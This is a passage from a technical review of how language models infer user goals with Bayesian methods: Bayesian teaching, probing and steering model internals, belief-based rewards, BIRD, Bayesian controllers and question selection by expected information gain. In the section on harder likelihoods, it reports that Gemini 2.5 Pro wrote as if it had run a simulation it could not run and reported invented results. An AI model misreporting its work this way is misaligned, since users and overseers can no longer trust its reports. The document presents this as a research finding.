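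They then tested the models on hotels, described by distance, price, rating and amenities, and on real products from a shopping site. In the shopping task, a user wants certain attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and the assistant sees only which products the user prefers. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Training | Hotels: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Shopping: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
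|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 41% | 36% | 54% | 59% | 43% |
| oracle, on flights | 53% | 56% | 48% | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Bayesian, on flights | 66% | 65% | 59% | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| directly on shopping | – | – | – | 84% | 82% | 81% |

The shopping result matters most for open-ended goals, because a Bayesian program for the shopping task is hard to write. It suggests that a designer can train a model on a small artificial problem with exact answers, then use it on a larger problem that has none.

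van Steenkiste and Linzen conclude that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The data also fit a more modest reading, in which the models learned to base a recommendation on what this user chose earlier, and not on what most people like. All three tasks use the same form of dialogue, so such a habit would carry over.

The accuracies by round are consistent with this reading. In shopping, Bayesian teaching put Gemma 13 points ahead of the untrained model after a single choice (59% compared with 46%). Over the next four rounds, the trained model gained 14 points and the untrained model gained 8. Llama gained 13 points over those rounds after Bayesian teaching and 14 after oracle teaching, so for Llama, the advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was in accuracy after the first choice rather than in later improvement. Without an exact posterior for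 shopping, nobody can measure how closely the models' updates followed Bayes' rule there.

### Five hundred real users

Simulated users always choose the flight that best matches their preference weights, and they hold unusual preferences as often as common ones. To test the models on real people, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants, who rated their own preferences and then chose from five sets of three flights. The models had to predict each choice from the earlier ones.

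The original models did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. Most participants liked cheap flights, so a model could predict many of their choices without learning anything about them individually. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round. Bayesian teaching beat oracle teaching in all three model families, but it beat the original model in only some of them. When users are this alike, a good guess about people in general can predict a person's choices as well as several rounds of learning about that person.

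All the scores were also lower than with simulated users, because people's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. Some mismatches may come from inattention, and others may arise because a few ratings and a weighted sum don't capture how people choose flights. Bayesian teaching improved Gemma more over the original model among participants whose choices matched their stated preferences in at least four of the five rounds.

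In another version, the researchers used the choices implied by each participant's ratings for the test questions but not for the conversation. The original Gemma started with the highest accuracy but got worse as the conversation went on, and the Gemma trained with Bayesian teaching had the highest accuracy by the end.

### What changed inside the model

A model could make good recommendations without holding probabilities about the user, by using a learned shortcut that usually leads to the same flight. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by looking inside the fine-tuned models, mainly the two versions of Gemma. They set four requirements of increasing strength: the model acts like a Bayesian, represents the right beliefs, uses those beliefs, and computes its choice from them as a Bayesian would.

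In the fifth round, Gemma made the same choice as the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases after Bayesian teaching and in 69% after oracle teaching. When the Bayesian-taught version disagreed, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. The oracle-taught version gave them 48% and 26%, so its errors were more frequent and less sensible.

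Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because the rounds come in random order to begin with, so a model that forgot early choices would also score about the same on average before and after shuffling.

A model that learned perfectly from the oracle would give each flight token the probability that the user chooses that flight. A model that learned perfectly from the Bayesian Assistant would put nearly all its probability on one flight, because it learns to predict what the assistant will recommend. In practice, the Bayesian-taught Gemma gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74 on average, and the oracle-taught Gemma gave its choice 0.72. Their accuracies in the original study were 76% and 61%, so the Bayesian-taught model looks about right on average and the oracle-taught model looks overconfident.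 This comparison is rough because it spans two test sets, and nothing in Bayesian teaching ensures that the Bayesian-taught model's probabilities would match its accuracy elsewhere.

**Representing.** A linear probe can read any one of a language model's layers. Using such probes, Tsvilodub and colleagues could estimate the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about each preference from about the fifteenth of Gemma's 42 layers onward. The KL divergence between the decoded beliefs and the assistant's beliefs before the last choice fell to 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching, compared with about 0.66 for a uniform guess. Yet in individual cases, the accuracy of the decoded belief did not predict how close the model's probabilities for the three flights came to the assistant's, so a belief that researchers can decode from a model may not affect its behavior.

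To test whether the model uses these beliefs, the researchers changed them directly. For each feature, they averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 training dialogues in which the Bayesian Assistant was surest of a preference, such as for long flights. They then blended this average equally with the model's activity on a new dialogue and checked whether its recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have.

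They scored the result by balanced accuracy, which averages how often the recommendation changes correctly when it should change and how often it stays the same when it should. A model that ignores the injection scores 0.5. The Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught one 0.52. Injecting random activity of the same strength had hardly any effect.

This is better evidence than the probes give, because it shows that the altered activity affects the choice. But the edit was large, covering 33 tokens and eight layers, and smaller edits had little effect. An average over 500 dialogues may also contain more than a belief about flight length. The researchers tuned the edit for the Bayesian-taught model, so the oracle-taught model might use its beliefs at other points. The effect was weaker in other models and close to chance in Qwen.

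Next, Tsvilodub and colleagues swapped the injected activity between the two versions of Gemma. Activity from the Bayesian-taught version raised the oracle-taught version's score from 0.52 to 0.61, while the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught version's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Because better beliefs alone did not close the gap, they infer that Bayesian teaching improves both the model's beliefs and how it turns them into a choice. Alternatively, the two versions may have learned to encode beliefs somewhat differently, so each decodes the other's imperfectly.

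Finally, they had ordinary code choose the flight using the beliefs decoded by the probes. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, these choices agreed with the Bayesian Assistant in 86% of cases, only 2 percentage points above the model's own rate. For the oracle-taught version, they agreed in 78%, a gain of 9 points. The Bayesian-taught model is "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" in the sense that exact calculation from the beliefs the probes find would hardly improve its choices. Its remaining disagreement with the assistant must therefore come from those beliefs. The oracle-taught model has information about the user that it doesn't fully use when choosing.

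That conclusion depends on the probes. If a better probe found more information in the model, the gain would be larger than 0.02, and the model would not be making full use of its beliefs. The probes were also trained on the Bayesian Assistant's exact beliefs, so they may do part of the inference themselves. The pattern in Gemma also appeared in Llama, where the gains were 0.03 after Bayesian teaching and 0.10 after oracle teaching, but not in Qwen, where they were 0.07 and 0.06.

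A further experiment tested how Gemma combines several choices. It could keep a running posterior and revise it each round, or go back over all the choices whenever it makes a recommendation. The two methods are mathematically equivalent. The researchers blocked the flow of information between parts of the dialogue so that the model could use only one of them. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only go back over all the choices, and to 56% when it could only pass a belief from round to round. Gemma may therefore depend more on going back over the choices than on a running posterior, though it evidently also relies on something that both restrictions removed.

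### Teaching the belief along with the action

In Bayesian teaching, a model sees only its teacher's actions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) compares this with also showing the model its teacher's beliefs. The teacher is a small Bayesian program that chooses its own questions, and the student is Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes and answers ten questions comparing films they have seen. The student must then pick the user's favourite among 40 films the user hasn't seen.

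| Student | Favourite film found |
|---|---|
| untrained | 3.2% |
| trained on questions and recommendations | 8.5% |
| trained to write down the belief as well | 34.5% |
| the teacher itself | 41.0% |

The student that wrote nothing down had learned to ask useful questions but not to work out what the answers implied. It did hardly any better when given the teacher's questions and answers instead of its own. Using exact inference on the student's own dialogue to make the recommendation recovered much of the teacher's success. The written belief helped with this inference by listing the estimated weights and, before the recommendation, a score for every film, so the student only had to pick the highest-scoring one.

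Writing the belief down made almost no difference in another task, working out hidden logic circuits, because the answers to the questions there make up most of the solution. A similar reason may help explain why guesses alone worked for flights. Each flight dialogue contains five recommendations, which show how the teacher's belief changes after every choice, whereas a film dialogue contains only one.

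Replacing the teacher program's approximate beliefs with nearly exact ones raised success on films from 34.5% to 40.9%. But on circuits it lowered the success of students that wrote no beliefs from 92% to 64%, although both versions of the teacher solved every circuit. Li and colleagues suspect that the more exact version's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was a much worse teacher, and its students solved almost no circuits.

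The skills did not transfer when the researchers trained students on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third. In every combination, success stayed within noise of the untrained model's. The tasks, which involve films, circuits, and guessing a word from feedback on its letters, differ far more than flights and hotels do. Both studies used small models, and Li and colleagues trained each student only once. Together, the studies suggest that a model can carry a way of learning from choices over to new products, but not that it acquires Bayesian inference as a general skill.

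### Rewards for accurate beliefs

Imitation isn't the only way to use an exact posterior. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it as a target for reinforcement learning. Their model sees evidence and states a probability $\hat p$, and the reward is

$$r = 1 - (\hat p - p^*)^2,$$

where $p^*$ is the exact posterior. The Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used to train confidence is also best, on average, when $\hat p = p^*$. But it compares $\hat p$ with the outcome, which varies by chance, while the posterior doesn't. This is much the same advantage that the Bayesian Assistant's guesses may have over the oracle's answers.

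The researchers also wanted to know whether better beliefs lead to better decisions. Suppose the penalty is 7 for making an unwanted cocoa and 3 for failing to make a wanted one, so that making it is worthwhile when the probability that it is wanted is above 0.7. The true posterior is 0.81, but the model states 0.6. Acting on 0.6 means making no cocoa, which has an expected penalty of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, while making it has an expected penalty of 0.19 × 7 = 1.33. The difference of 1.10 is the loss due to the belief. If the model makes the cocoa anyway, its total loss is zero, and the step from belief to action has a loss of −1.10 because it cancelled the error.

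Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks, which used tables of past cases, weather descriptions, and clinical notes. Rewarding the model only for its beliefs made them more accurate on all three tasks, but its decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding it only for its decisions improved them and barely changed its beliefs. Each skill mostly needed its own training, as in the flight task, where training Gemma on ratings did less to improve its recommendations.

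Dividing the training between beliefs and decisions improved both, whether or not the model could see its stated belief when deciding. Another version rewarded the model for stating a belief and then acting on it in the same conversation. This method was among the best when tested in the same format, but it helped less when the belief and decision came from separate conversations. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar. The improvements also carried over to costs not used in training.

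### Rewards for consistency

All these methods need a target posterior. Training a model only to be consistent with itself needs no reference answers, so it would suit goals that nobody has recorded. In an early example, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) found that small models gradually became more coherent as they trained on automatically generated texts.

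Kim and colleagues, who had found that a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same question repeatedly and then settle, trained models to start where they would end up. Write $\bar p_k$ for the model's average distribution over its $k$-th answer. For an earlier answer $j$ and a later one $k$, the loss is

$$-\sum_a \bar p_k(a)\,\log \bar p_j(a),$$

and training treats the later distribution as fixed, so only the earlier one moves. If a model gives cocoa 0.3 on its first answer and 0.4 on average by its sixth, training pulls the first towards 0.4.

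This greatly reduced the drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. It also changed Llama's calibration on multiple-choice questions, with little effect on accuracy. When the prompt included five answers the model had sampled beforehand, ECE was lower than with ordinary questioning on all three tests (for example, 0.07 instead of 0.11 on common-sense questions). With only one such answer, ECE was higher than with ordinary questioning on two of the three tests (0.19 instead of 0.13, and 0.114 instead of 0.107).

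Kim and colleagues note that this kind of consistency is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration, and that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true. If 30% of visitors want cocoa, moving the first answer from 0.3 to 0.4 makes it less accurate. The method also trains the model on its own answers, not on anything a person says. A model that gives cocoa 0.4 whatever the visitor asks for has no drift, so an assistant would still need other training to learn from its user.

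All of these training experiments except Betz and Richardson's used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would gain as much. Such models may need the training less, since Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models came close to exact posteriors without it.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

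A model trained to imitate a Bayesian program learns the program's assumptions along with its arithmetic. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that every user wants more of a feature, wants less of it, or doesn't care. Suppose a traveller who likes to leave around noon picks the noon flight over two others that differ only in leaving at 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Anyone who wanted an early departure would have taken the first flight, and anyone who wanted a late one the last. That leaves only the 124 candidates who don't care about departure time, so the assistant assigns probability 1 to the false conclusion that this traveller doesn't care. A language model may have learned that people dislike both early and late flights, but training on the assistant's guesses rewards it for ignoring this.

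Training on the teacher's prior can also replace useful expectations the model already had. With real users, the original Gemma started ahead because its expectations about travellers were roughly right, while the Bayesian Assistant treats a taste for expensive flights as just as likely as a taste for cheap ones. The experiment with three priors doesn't show how much this matters in practice, because every preference was equally common among its simulated users, which favours the uniform prior. For an assistant that people will use, a designer could generate the training dialogues with a prior based on real travellers.

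The assumption about how people choose is probably the least realistic. The Bayesian Assistant eliminates a candidate after one choice that doesn't fit. If people's choices match their stated preferences 60% of the time, and mismatches are independent, the chance that five choices all match is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. In the other 92% of dialogues, the assistant would permanently rule out the person's stated preferences. A softer likelihood would give the favourite flight a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2. A mismatch would then reduce a candidate's odds by a factor of three relative to one that predicted the choice, and later choices could restore them.

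The fine-tuned models did not fully inherit this fault. With real users, they were more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian-taught Gemma was also more accurate than its teacher with simulated users who chose a wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time. It had presumably learned to favour flights that fit the earlier choices without learning to eliminate candidates exactly, so one odd choice reduced its accuracy less. This robustness was luck, and a designer who wants it would do better to include human error in the teacher's likelihood than to rely on imperfect imitation.

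A good teacher also doesn't show its student how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes. In the word-guessing task of Li and colleagues, the student lists the words that are still possible. In about 2% of games, it wrongly crossed out the secret word, a situation that never occurred in the teacher's games, and then repeated the same guess until it ran out of attempts.

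## Letting reasoning or outside code do the inference

A designer can also get better updates without training the model. The model still supplies the candidate goals and the probabilities, but it then works through Bayes' rule in writing or passes the numbers to a program that applies the rule, instead of giving the posterior immediately.

### Dividing the work

Systems differ in how much of the inference they leave to outside code. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot must work out which structure its human partner has in mind. For each candidate, a language model predicts the partner's actions and rates how well they fit what the partner did, and the system uses the ratings as likelihoods. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes a whole probabilistic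 program describing how hidden causes produce observations, and running the program gives the posterior. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), hypotheses mix ordinary language with code, and a probabilistic procedure revises them as evidence arrives. Because a language model supplies both the robot's ratings and the contents of the probabilistic program, the outside calculation guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct.

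Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, measured the effect of having a program do the arithmetic. In their main example, someone looking for lunch passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until they can see that the Japanese one is closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most and Chinese food second. This explanation got 48% of the probability when GPT-4o estimated how likely each move was under each of 20 hypotheses and a program applied Bayes' rule, but only 1% when GPT-4o stated the posterior directly.

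In a second experiment with seven models, Gelpí and colleagues also let each model calculate the posterior from its own table of likelihoods. Gemma 2 and Mixtral did much worse than the program, but GPT-4o did as well as the program. GPT-4o therefore benefited from spelling out the likelihoods, not from leaving the multiplication to a program.

The method also raised GPT-4's accuracy in inferring which object a person was looking for in an apartment, from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for human judges. But when the person had a false belief about where things were, accuracy was only 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for the judges. The method applied Bayes' rule the same way in every case, so the weakness was probably in the likelihoods.

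### Two tests with a reference posterior

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models can do the whole calculation themselves. Their first task is 20 Questions with 40 target animals. The model keeps a changing list of candidates and, after each answer, estimates the probability that each candidate fits all the answers so far. These estimates, rescaled to sum to 1, are its posterior. To get the reference posterior, the researchers ask the same model for the probability of each individual answer given each animal, then multiply the probabilities for each animal. A model that gives a high probability to kiwis being able to fly could still score perfectly, as long as its overall estimates reflect that error.

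The other task, ProteinWorld, has a reference that doesn't depend on the model. The model must identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments, and the prompt states every probability it needs. Each world has eight proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments, with randomly generated numbers that no model can have memorised. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and each protein's values for that attribute follow a normal distribution with a stated mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If a result $y$ lies $d = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ standard deviations from the mean, its likelihood is

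$$\frac{e^{-d^2/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

In a small example with four equally probable proteins, the experiment gave −1.47. The last column shows Gemma 4 31B's answer without reasoning.

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Exact posterior | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 |
| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
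| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma ranked the proteins correctly, but it treated evidence of 29 to 1 as if it were 1.8 to 1, an update slope of 0.17. With reasoning turned on, it calculated each likelihood step by step and got the exact posterior.

Filbry and colleagues used two measures in both tasks. The first is the KL divergence between the model's posterior and the correct one for the same evidence. The second is how much less probability the model gives to the right answer than an oracle does. The oracle is a program that updates exactly and chooses its own questions or experiments, so the second measure also includes the effect of choosing worse experiments because of a wrong belief.

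Without reasoning, all five models diverged from the correct posterior after a few pieces of evidence in both 20 Questions and the simple ProteinWorld. They ended at least 30 percentage points behind the oracle, and the weaker ones almost never identified the animal.

Three of the five models could also reason before answering, and this helped all three. In the simple ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they ran, and Gemma 4 31B matched the oracle throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking posteriors that were already right, which would be a lot of computation for an assistant that updates after every remark.

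In 20 Questions the improvement was smaller. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions, and the other two models diverged more. Some of the improvement may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers read token probabilities from the models without reasoning but had the reasoning models write out their probabilities. In ProteinWorld every model wrote out its probabilities, so that result is better evidence that reasoning itself helps.

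### Code for harder likelihoods

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another through nonlinear functions such as squares, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several attributes. The likelihood of a result is then an average over all possible values of the hidden attributes, and no formula gives it exactly. A program can estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes and averages the probability of the result under each set.

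Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, the model set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. It could not run one, but wrote as if it had and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations that ruled out two proteins completely. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation.

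| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With Python | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Glycorectin | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Luminase | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The reference is itself a simulation with 30,000 draws per protein. Gemini's program used a million, so its answer may be more accurate. Across all runs, access to Python brought the divergence and the gap to the oracle close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and there is little reason to expect newer models to do worse. Gemma 4 31B detected that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing results.

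### Exact arithmetic on a wrong likelihood

These results don't settle whether a model can infer a person's goal, because the prompt in ProteinWorld contains the likelihoods or everything needed to compute them. But nobody can give an assistant the probability that a person who wants cocoa will say "I'd like something warm".

Suppose cocoa and noodles start at even odds. Noodles are warm too, and the remark is really only twice as probable from someone who wants cocoa. But the model has learned to associate it with hot drinks and puts the ratio at 10 to 1. The visitor then makes more remarks, each independent of the others and misjudged in the same way. A program that applies Bayes' rule without error gives these probabilities of cocoa:

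| Remarks | With the model's ratio of 10 | With the true ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.89 |

An assistant that acts once its probability reaches 0.95 would make cocoa after two remarks, and one visitor in five would get the wrong thing. With the true ratio, it would wait for five remarks. The test that Filbry and colleagues ran on 20 Questions would not detect this error, because its reference posterior would use the same ratio of 10.

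The likelihoods in 20 Questions are also unusually easy to estimate. Most depend on facts about animals, such as whether a giraffe has hooves, and a language model plays the person who answers. A real person's choice of words is much harder to predict.

Reasoning might correct the ratio as well as the arithmetic if it takes into account that noodles are warm, but Filbry and colleagues did not test this. When GPT-4o predicted people's choices between gambles, reasoning improved its predictions but also led it to greatly overestimate how rational those choices would be. Exact calculation from beliefs decoded inside a model has the same limit, as Tsvilodub and colleagues found with the Bayesian-taught Gemma.

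### BIRD

One way to get better probabilities is to ask the model only for rough estimates. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this for decisions with two possible outcomes, such as whether to build a charging station at a given site.

The language model first writes sentences describing situations that would favour each outcome, then summarises them as factors with a few possible values, such as heavy or light traffic. The system then gives it up to 128 random combinations, each with one value per factor, and the model rates the outcome under each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The system converts these ratings into numbers, such as 20% for "unlikely" and 80% for "likely".

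A separate program then fits a probability $p_j$ to each factor value, so that the following formula reproduces the ratings as closely as possible:

$$P(O \mid f_1,\dots,f_N) = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}.$$

Here $O$ is the outcome and $f_1,\dots,f_N$ are the factor values. The formula starts from even odds and adds up the log-odds from each factor, so two factors that each give a probability of 0.75 on their own give 0.9 together. Fitting many ratings at once also averages out some of the errors in individual ratings. For a real case, the language model identifies which factor values the description implies, and the program averages over the factors that the description doesn't mention.

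Feng and colleagues tested the probabilities on 350 pairs of conditions, where both conditions in a pair favoured the same outcome. People judged which condition favoured it more, or whether the two were equal. Each system gave each condition a probability without seeing the other condition in the pair. BIRD, using Llama models with 70 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.59, which in this setting is close to the share of pairs it got right. GPT-4, reasoning step by step and stating a probability, scored 0.29, below the 0.33 that random guessing would score. Ties may explain part of GPT-4's low score, because a model that states coarse probabilities will often give two conditions the same one, while people called only 12% of the pairs equal.

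Most of this gain came from breaking the problem into factors. The Llama 3.1 version scored 0.59 after fitting and 0.57 without it, when every factor value was fixed at 75%, 50% or 25% depending on which outcome it favoured.

Fitting mattered more when the task was to choose the likelier outcome, raising the same model's accuracy by 6 to 9 points on three sets of problems. But BIRD beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by less than two points on each set. With the older Llama 2, BIRD was more accurate than step-by-step reasoning on one set and less accurate on the other two, by 3 and 5 points.

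The pairs show whether BIRD orders cases as people do, not whether its probabilities are calibrated. Feng and colleagues asked seven people for absolute probabilities, but the seven could not agree.

BIRD also assumes that every value of an unmentioned factor is equally probable, regardless of other available information, which would be risky for goals. Suppose the factors for cocoa are the weather and whether the visitor feels cold. Cold weather gives cocoa a probability of 0.6, feeling cold gives it 0.8, and not feeling cold gives it 0.2. If the only information available is that the weather is cold, BIRD assumes an even chance that the visitor feels cold and puts cocoa at 0.56. If nine in ten visitors feel cold in such weather, the same formula should give 0.80.

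### Whether strict outside control is still needed

In BED-LLM, the question-asking system by Choudhury and colleagues, the language model only makes proposals and judges one answer for one animal at a time, and a program does the rest. Such systems made sense for models that updated badly by themselves, but Filbry and colleagues ask whether reasoning models still need them.

Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt on three open-weight reasoning models. The prompt told the model to list up to ten animals that were still possible, propose questions, estimate how informative each would be, and ask the best one. The model did all of this in its reasoning and returned only the question. Choudhury and colleagues had found BED-LLM clearly better than a prompt of this kind with earlier models. The newer models identified the animals about as well with the prompt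 as with BED-LLM, and at some points in the game they did better with the prompt. Filbry and colleagues conclude that strict outside control "may no longer be necessary" for modern reasoning models.

That seems right for this game, but the comparison measured only how often the model found the animal. The prompted model never stated a posterior, so nobody could check one or use it to decide when to act. The prompt also described BED-LLM's own procedure, so the result is better evidence for letting the model carry out a method than for letting it choose one. A program that kept the prior and the full likelihoods, which BED-LLM's equal weights discard, might still have an advantage.

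### Keeping a written belief

Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping some outside structure. The model would do the updating, with reasoning and tools, while the system kept an explicit record of the current probabilities. People can inspect such a record, and it carries the same numbers from one conversation to the next, whereas models' own probabilities are often incoherent across conversations. They leave building such a system to future work.

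Some evidence suggests that models don't keep this kind of information reliably unless it is written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models secretly chose one of ten numbers and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers asked in a separate branch of the conversation which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's reply changed in 43% of turns, although a language model judge found no contradictions in its answers. Reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its number in 38% of turns without reasoning and 54% with it.

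An assistant could have a similar problem with probabilities, although a secret number isn't a belief about a user, and a model that never wrote its number down may not have chosen one. If the assistant works out in its reasoning that cocoa has a probability of 0.8, and the software deletes that reasoning before the next turn, the model has to infer everything again from the conversation and may arrive at a different number.

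A written record can also preserve mistakes. If Gemini's approximate posterior in the protein example became the next prior, no later evidence could raise the probabilities of the two proteins at zero, although their true probabilities were 0.16 and 0.26. A visible earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change that answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma 3. A designer can reduce both problems by keeping the original remarks alongside the probabilities and occasionally recalculating from the remarks.

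### A Bayesian controller

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend a larger role for outside code. They argue that language models needn't be Bayesian themselves, but that the software deciding which models and tools to call should be. This controller keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the task and treats every message from a model as a noisy measurement. If source $i$ sends message $z$, the controller updates its belief $r$ in hypothesis $h$ by

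$$r_{\text{new}}(h) \propto r_{\text{old}}(h)\,p_i(z \mid h)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The exponent $\alpha_i$ sets how much weight the controller gives to evidence from that source. With $\alpha_i = 0.30$, evidence that the source rates at 10 to 1 counts as 2 to 1, which is the right correction for the remark about something warm. The exponent works like the single factor used to shrink evidence in forecasting, except that each source has its own value.

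If a source gives a posterior instead of a likelihood, the controller divides it by the prior to recover the evidence, which avoids counting the prior twice. For example, if 30% of visitors want cocoa and a model that has read this visitor's message gives a probability of 70%, the odds have moved from 0.43 to 2.33, so the message counts as evidence of 5.4 to 1.

Papamarkou and colleagues also warn against treating repeated calls to a model as independent. If an assistant queries the same model three times about one remark and multiplies three results of 10 to 1, it gets 1,000 to 1 from a single piece of evidence. If the results are copies of one another, raising each to the power of one third before multiplying brings the total back to 10 to 1.

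Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the exponents by comparing the sources' past errors and giving the more accurate sources larger exponents. This doesn't help an assistant that relies on one language model, because a lone source always gets the maximum exponent, which the designer has to choose. They also mention tuning the exponents on past tasks with known outcomes, which would work for a single source.

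The paper argues for a design and reports no experiments. It acknowledges that prompting works well for short tasks with low stakes, and that there is little evidence so far that doing better requires an explicit Bayesian controller. It predicts that the controller will matter more in long tasks, where uncertainty accumulates and sources of evidence overlap. Filbry and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this prediction, because the animal game is short and has clear answers.

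For goal inference, the strongest argument for a controller is that it can learn from many users how strongly a remark should count as evidence. A reasoning model that sees only one conversation can multiply its likelihoods perfectly and still have no way to discover that a likelihood ratio it set at 10 should be 2. A shop could estimate that correction by recording which cakes people return, but if an assistant's users never reveal what they wanted, its designer would have to guess the correcting exponent.

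## Choosing questions and deciding when to act

An assistant can ask a person what they want instead of waiting for them to reveal it. Each question takes some of the person's time, so the assistant has to predict how much the answer would help. It makes that prediction with the same probabilities it uses to infer the goal, so errors in those probabilities affect what it asks and when it stops asking.

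### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. In bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when one possibility is certain, 1 for two equally likely possibilities and 2 for four. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the average drop in the entropy of the goal $g$ once the person gives an answer $a$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[P(g)] - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H[P(g \mid a,q)].$$

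An equivalent form swaps the goal and the answer:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[P(a \mid q)] - \sum_g P(g)\,H[P(a \mid g,q)].$$

This form starts with the uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew the goal. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to cocoa and 0.7 to noodles, and considers asking "Sweet or savoury?" Someone who wants cocoa says "sweet" 90% of the time, and someone who wants noodles says it 10% of the time. The first form gives 0.88 − 0.43 and the second gives 0.92 − 0.47, both about 0.46 bits.

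The second form is much easier to compute with a language model. For a yes-or-no question, it requires only one probability per candidate goal, while the first form requires a distribution over goals after every possible answer. When Choudhury and colleagues computed the gain from uncertainty over goals, 100 animal games with one model took 41 hours, compared with two and a half hours using their usual method.

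They illustrate the second form with a game in which the assistant has to identify a celebrity. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, because about half the candidates are European. Anyone who knew the celebrity could answer with little doubt, so the remaining entropy is 0.17 and the question is worth 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But knowing who the person is barely helps to answer it, so 0.88 bits remain and the question is worth 0.01. (The numbers are illustrative.)

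Several earlier systems assumed that each goal fixes the answer to every question. The subtracted term is then zero, and the two questions look about equally good. An assistant that makes this assumption could try to learn somebody's taste in films by asking about their favourite ice cream, because it can't predict the answer, even though the answer has no bearing on films.

### BED-LLM's loop and results

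BED-LLM starts each turn of 20 Questions by updating its filtered list of about 15 equally weighted candidate goals. The language model then uses this list to propose up to 15 questions that would divide it roughly evenly. For each question and candidate, the model gives the probability of each answer, and a program computes each question's expected information gain. The system asks the highest-scoring question, adds the answer to the history and starts again. If only one candidate is left, it asks whether that candidate is correct.

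Averaging over fifteen candidates, rather than every possible animal or celebrity, can be enough because the system only needs to rank the questions. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, ten candidates produced the same ranking of five questions as 85 did.

For every combination of model and target set, BED-LLM identified the target more often than direct prompting, in which the model writes its next question without any added method. Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points. They also tested changing one part of the system at a time. The table averages their results over six models and three target sets. On these 18 combinations alone, the gain over direct prompting is 40 points.

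| Version | Targets identified |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| scores questions by answer entropy alone | 58% |
| asks for the answer first, then the goal | 42% |
| lets the model pick from the proposed questions | 39% |
| uses the model's own distribution over goals | 27% |
| direct prompting | 30% |

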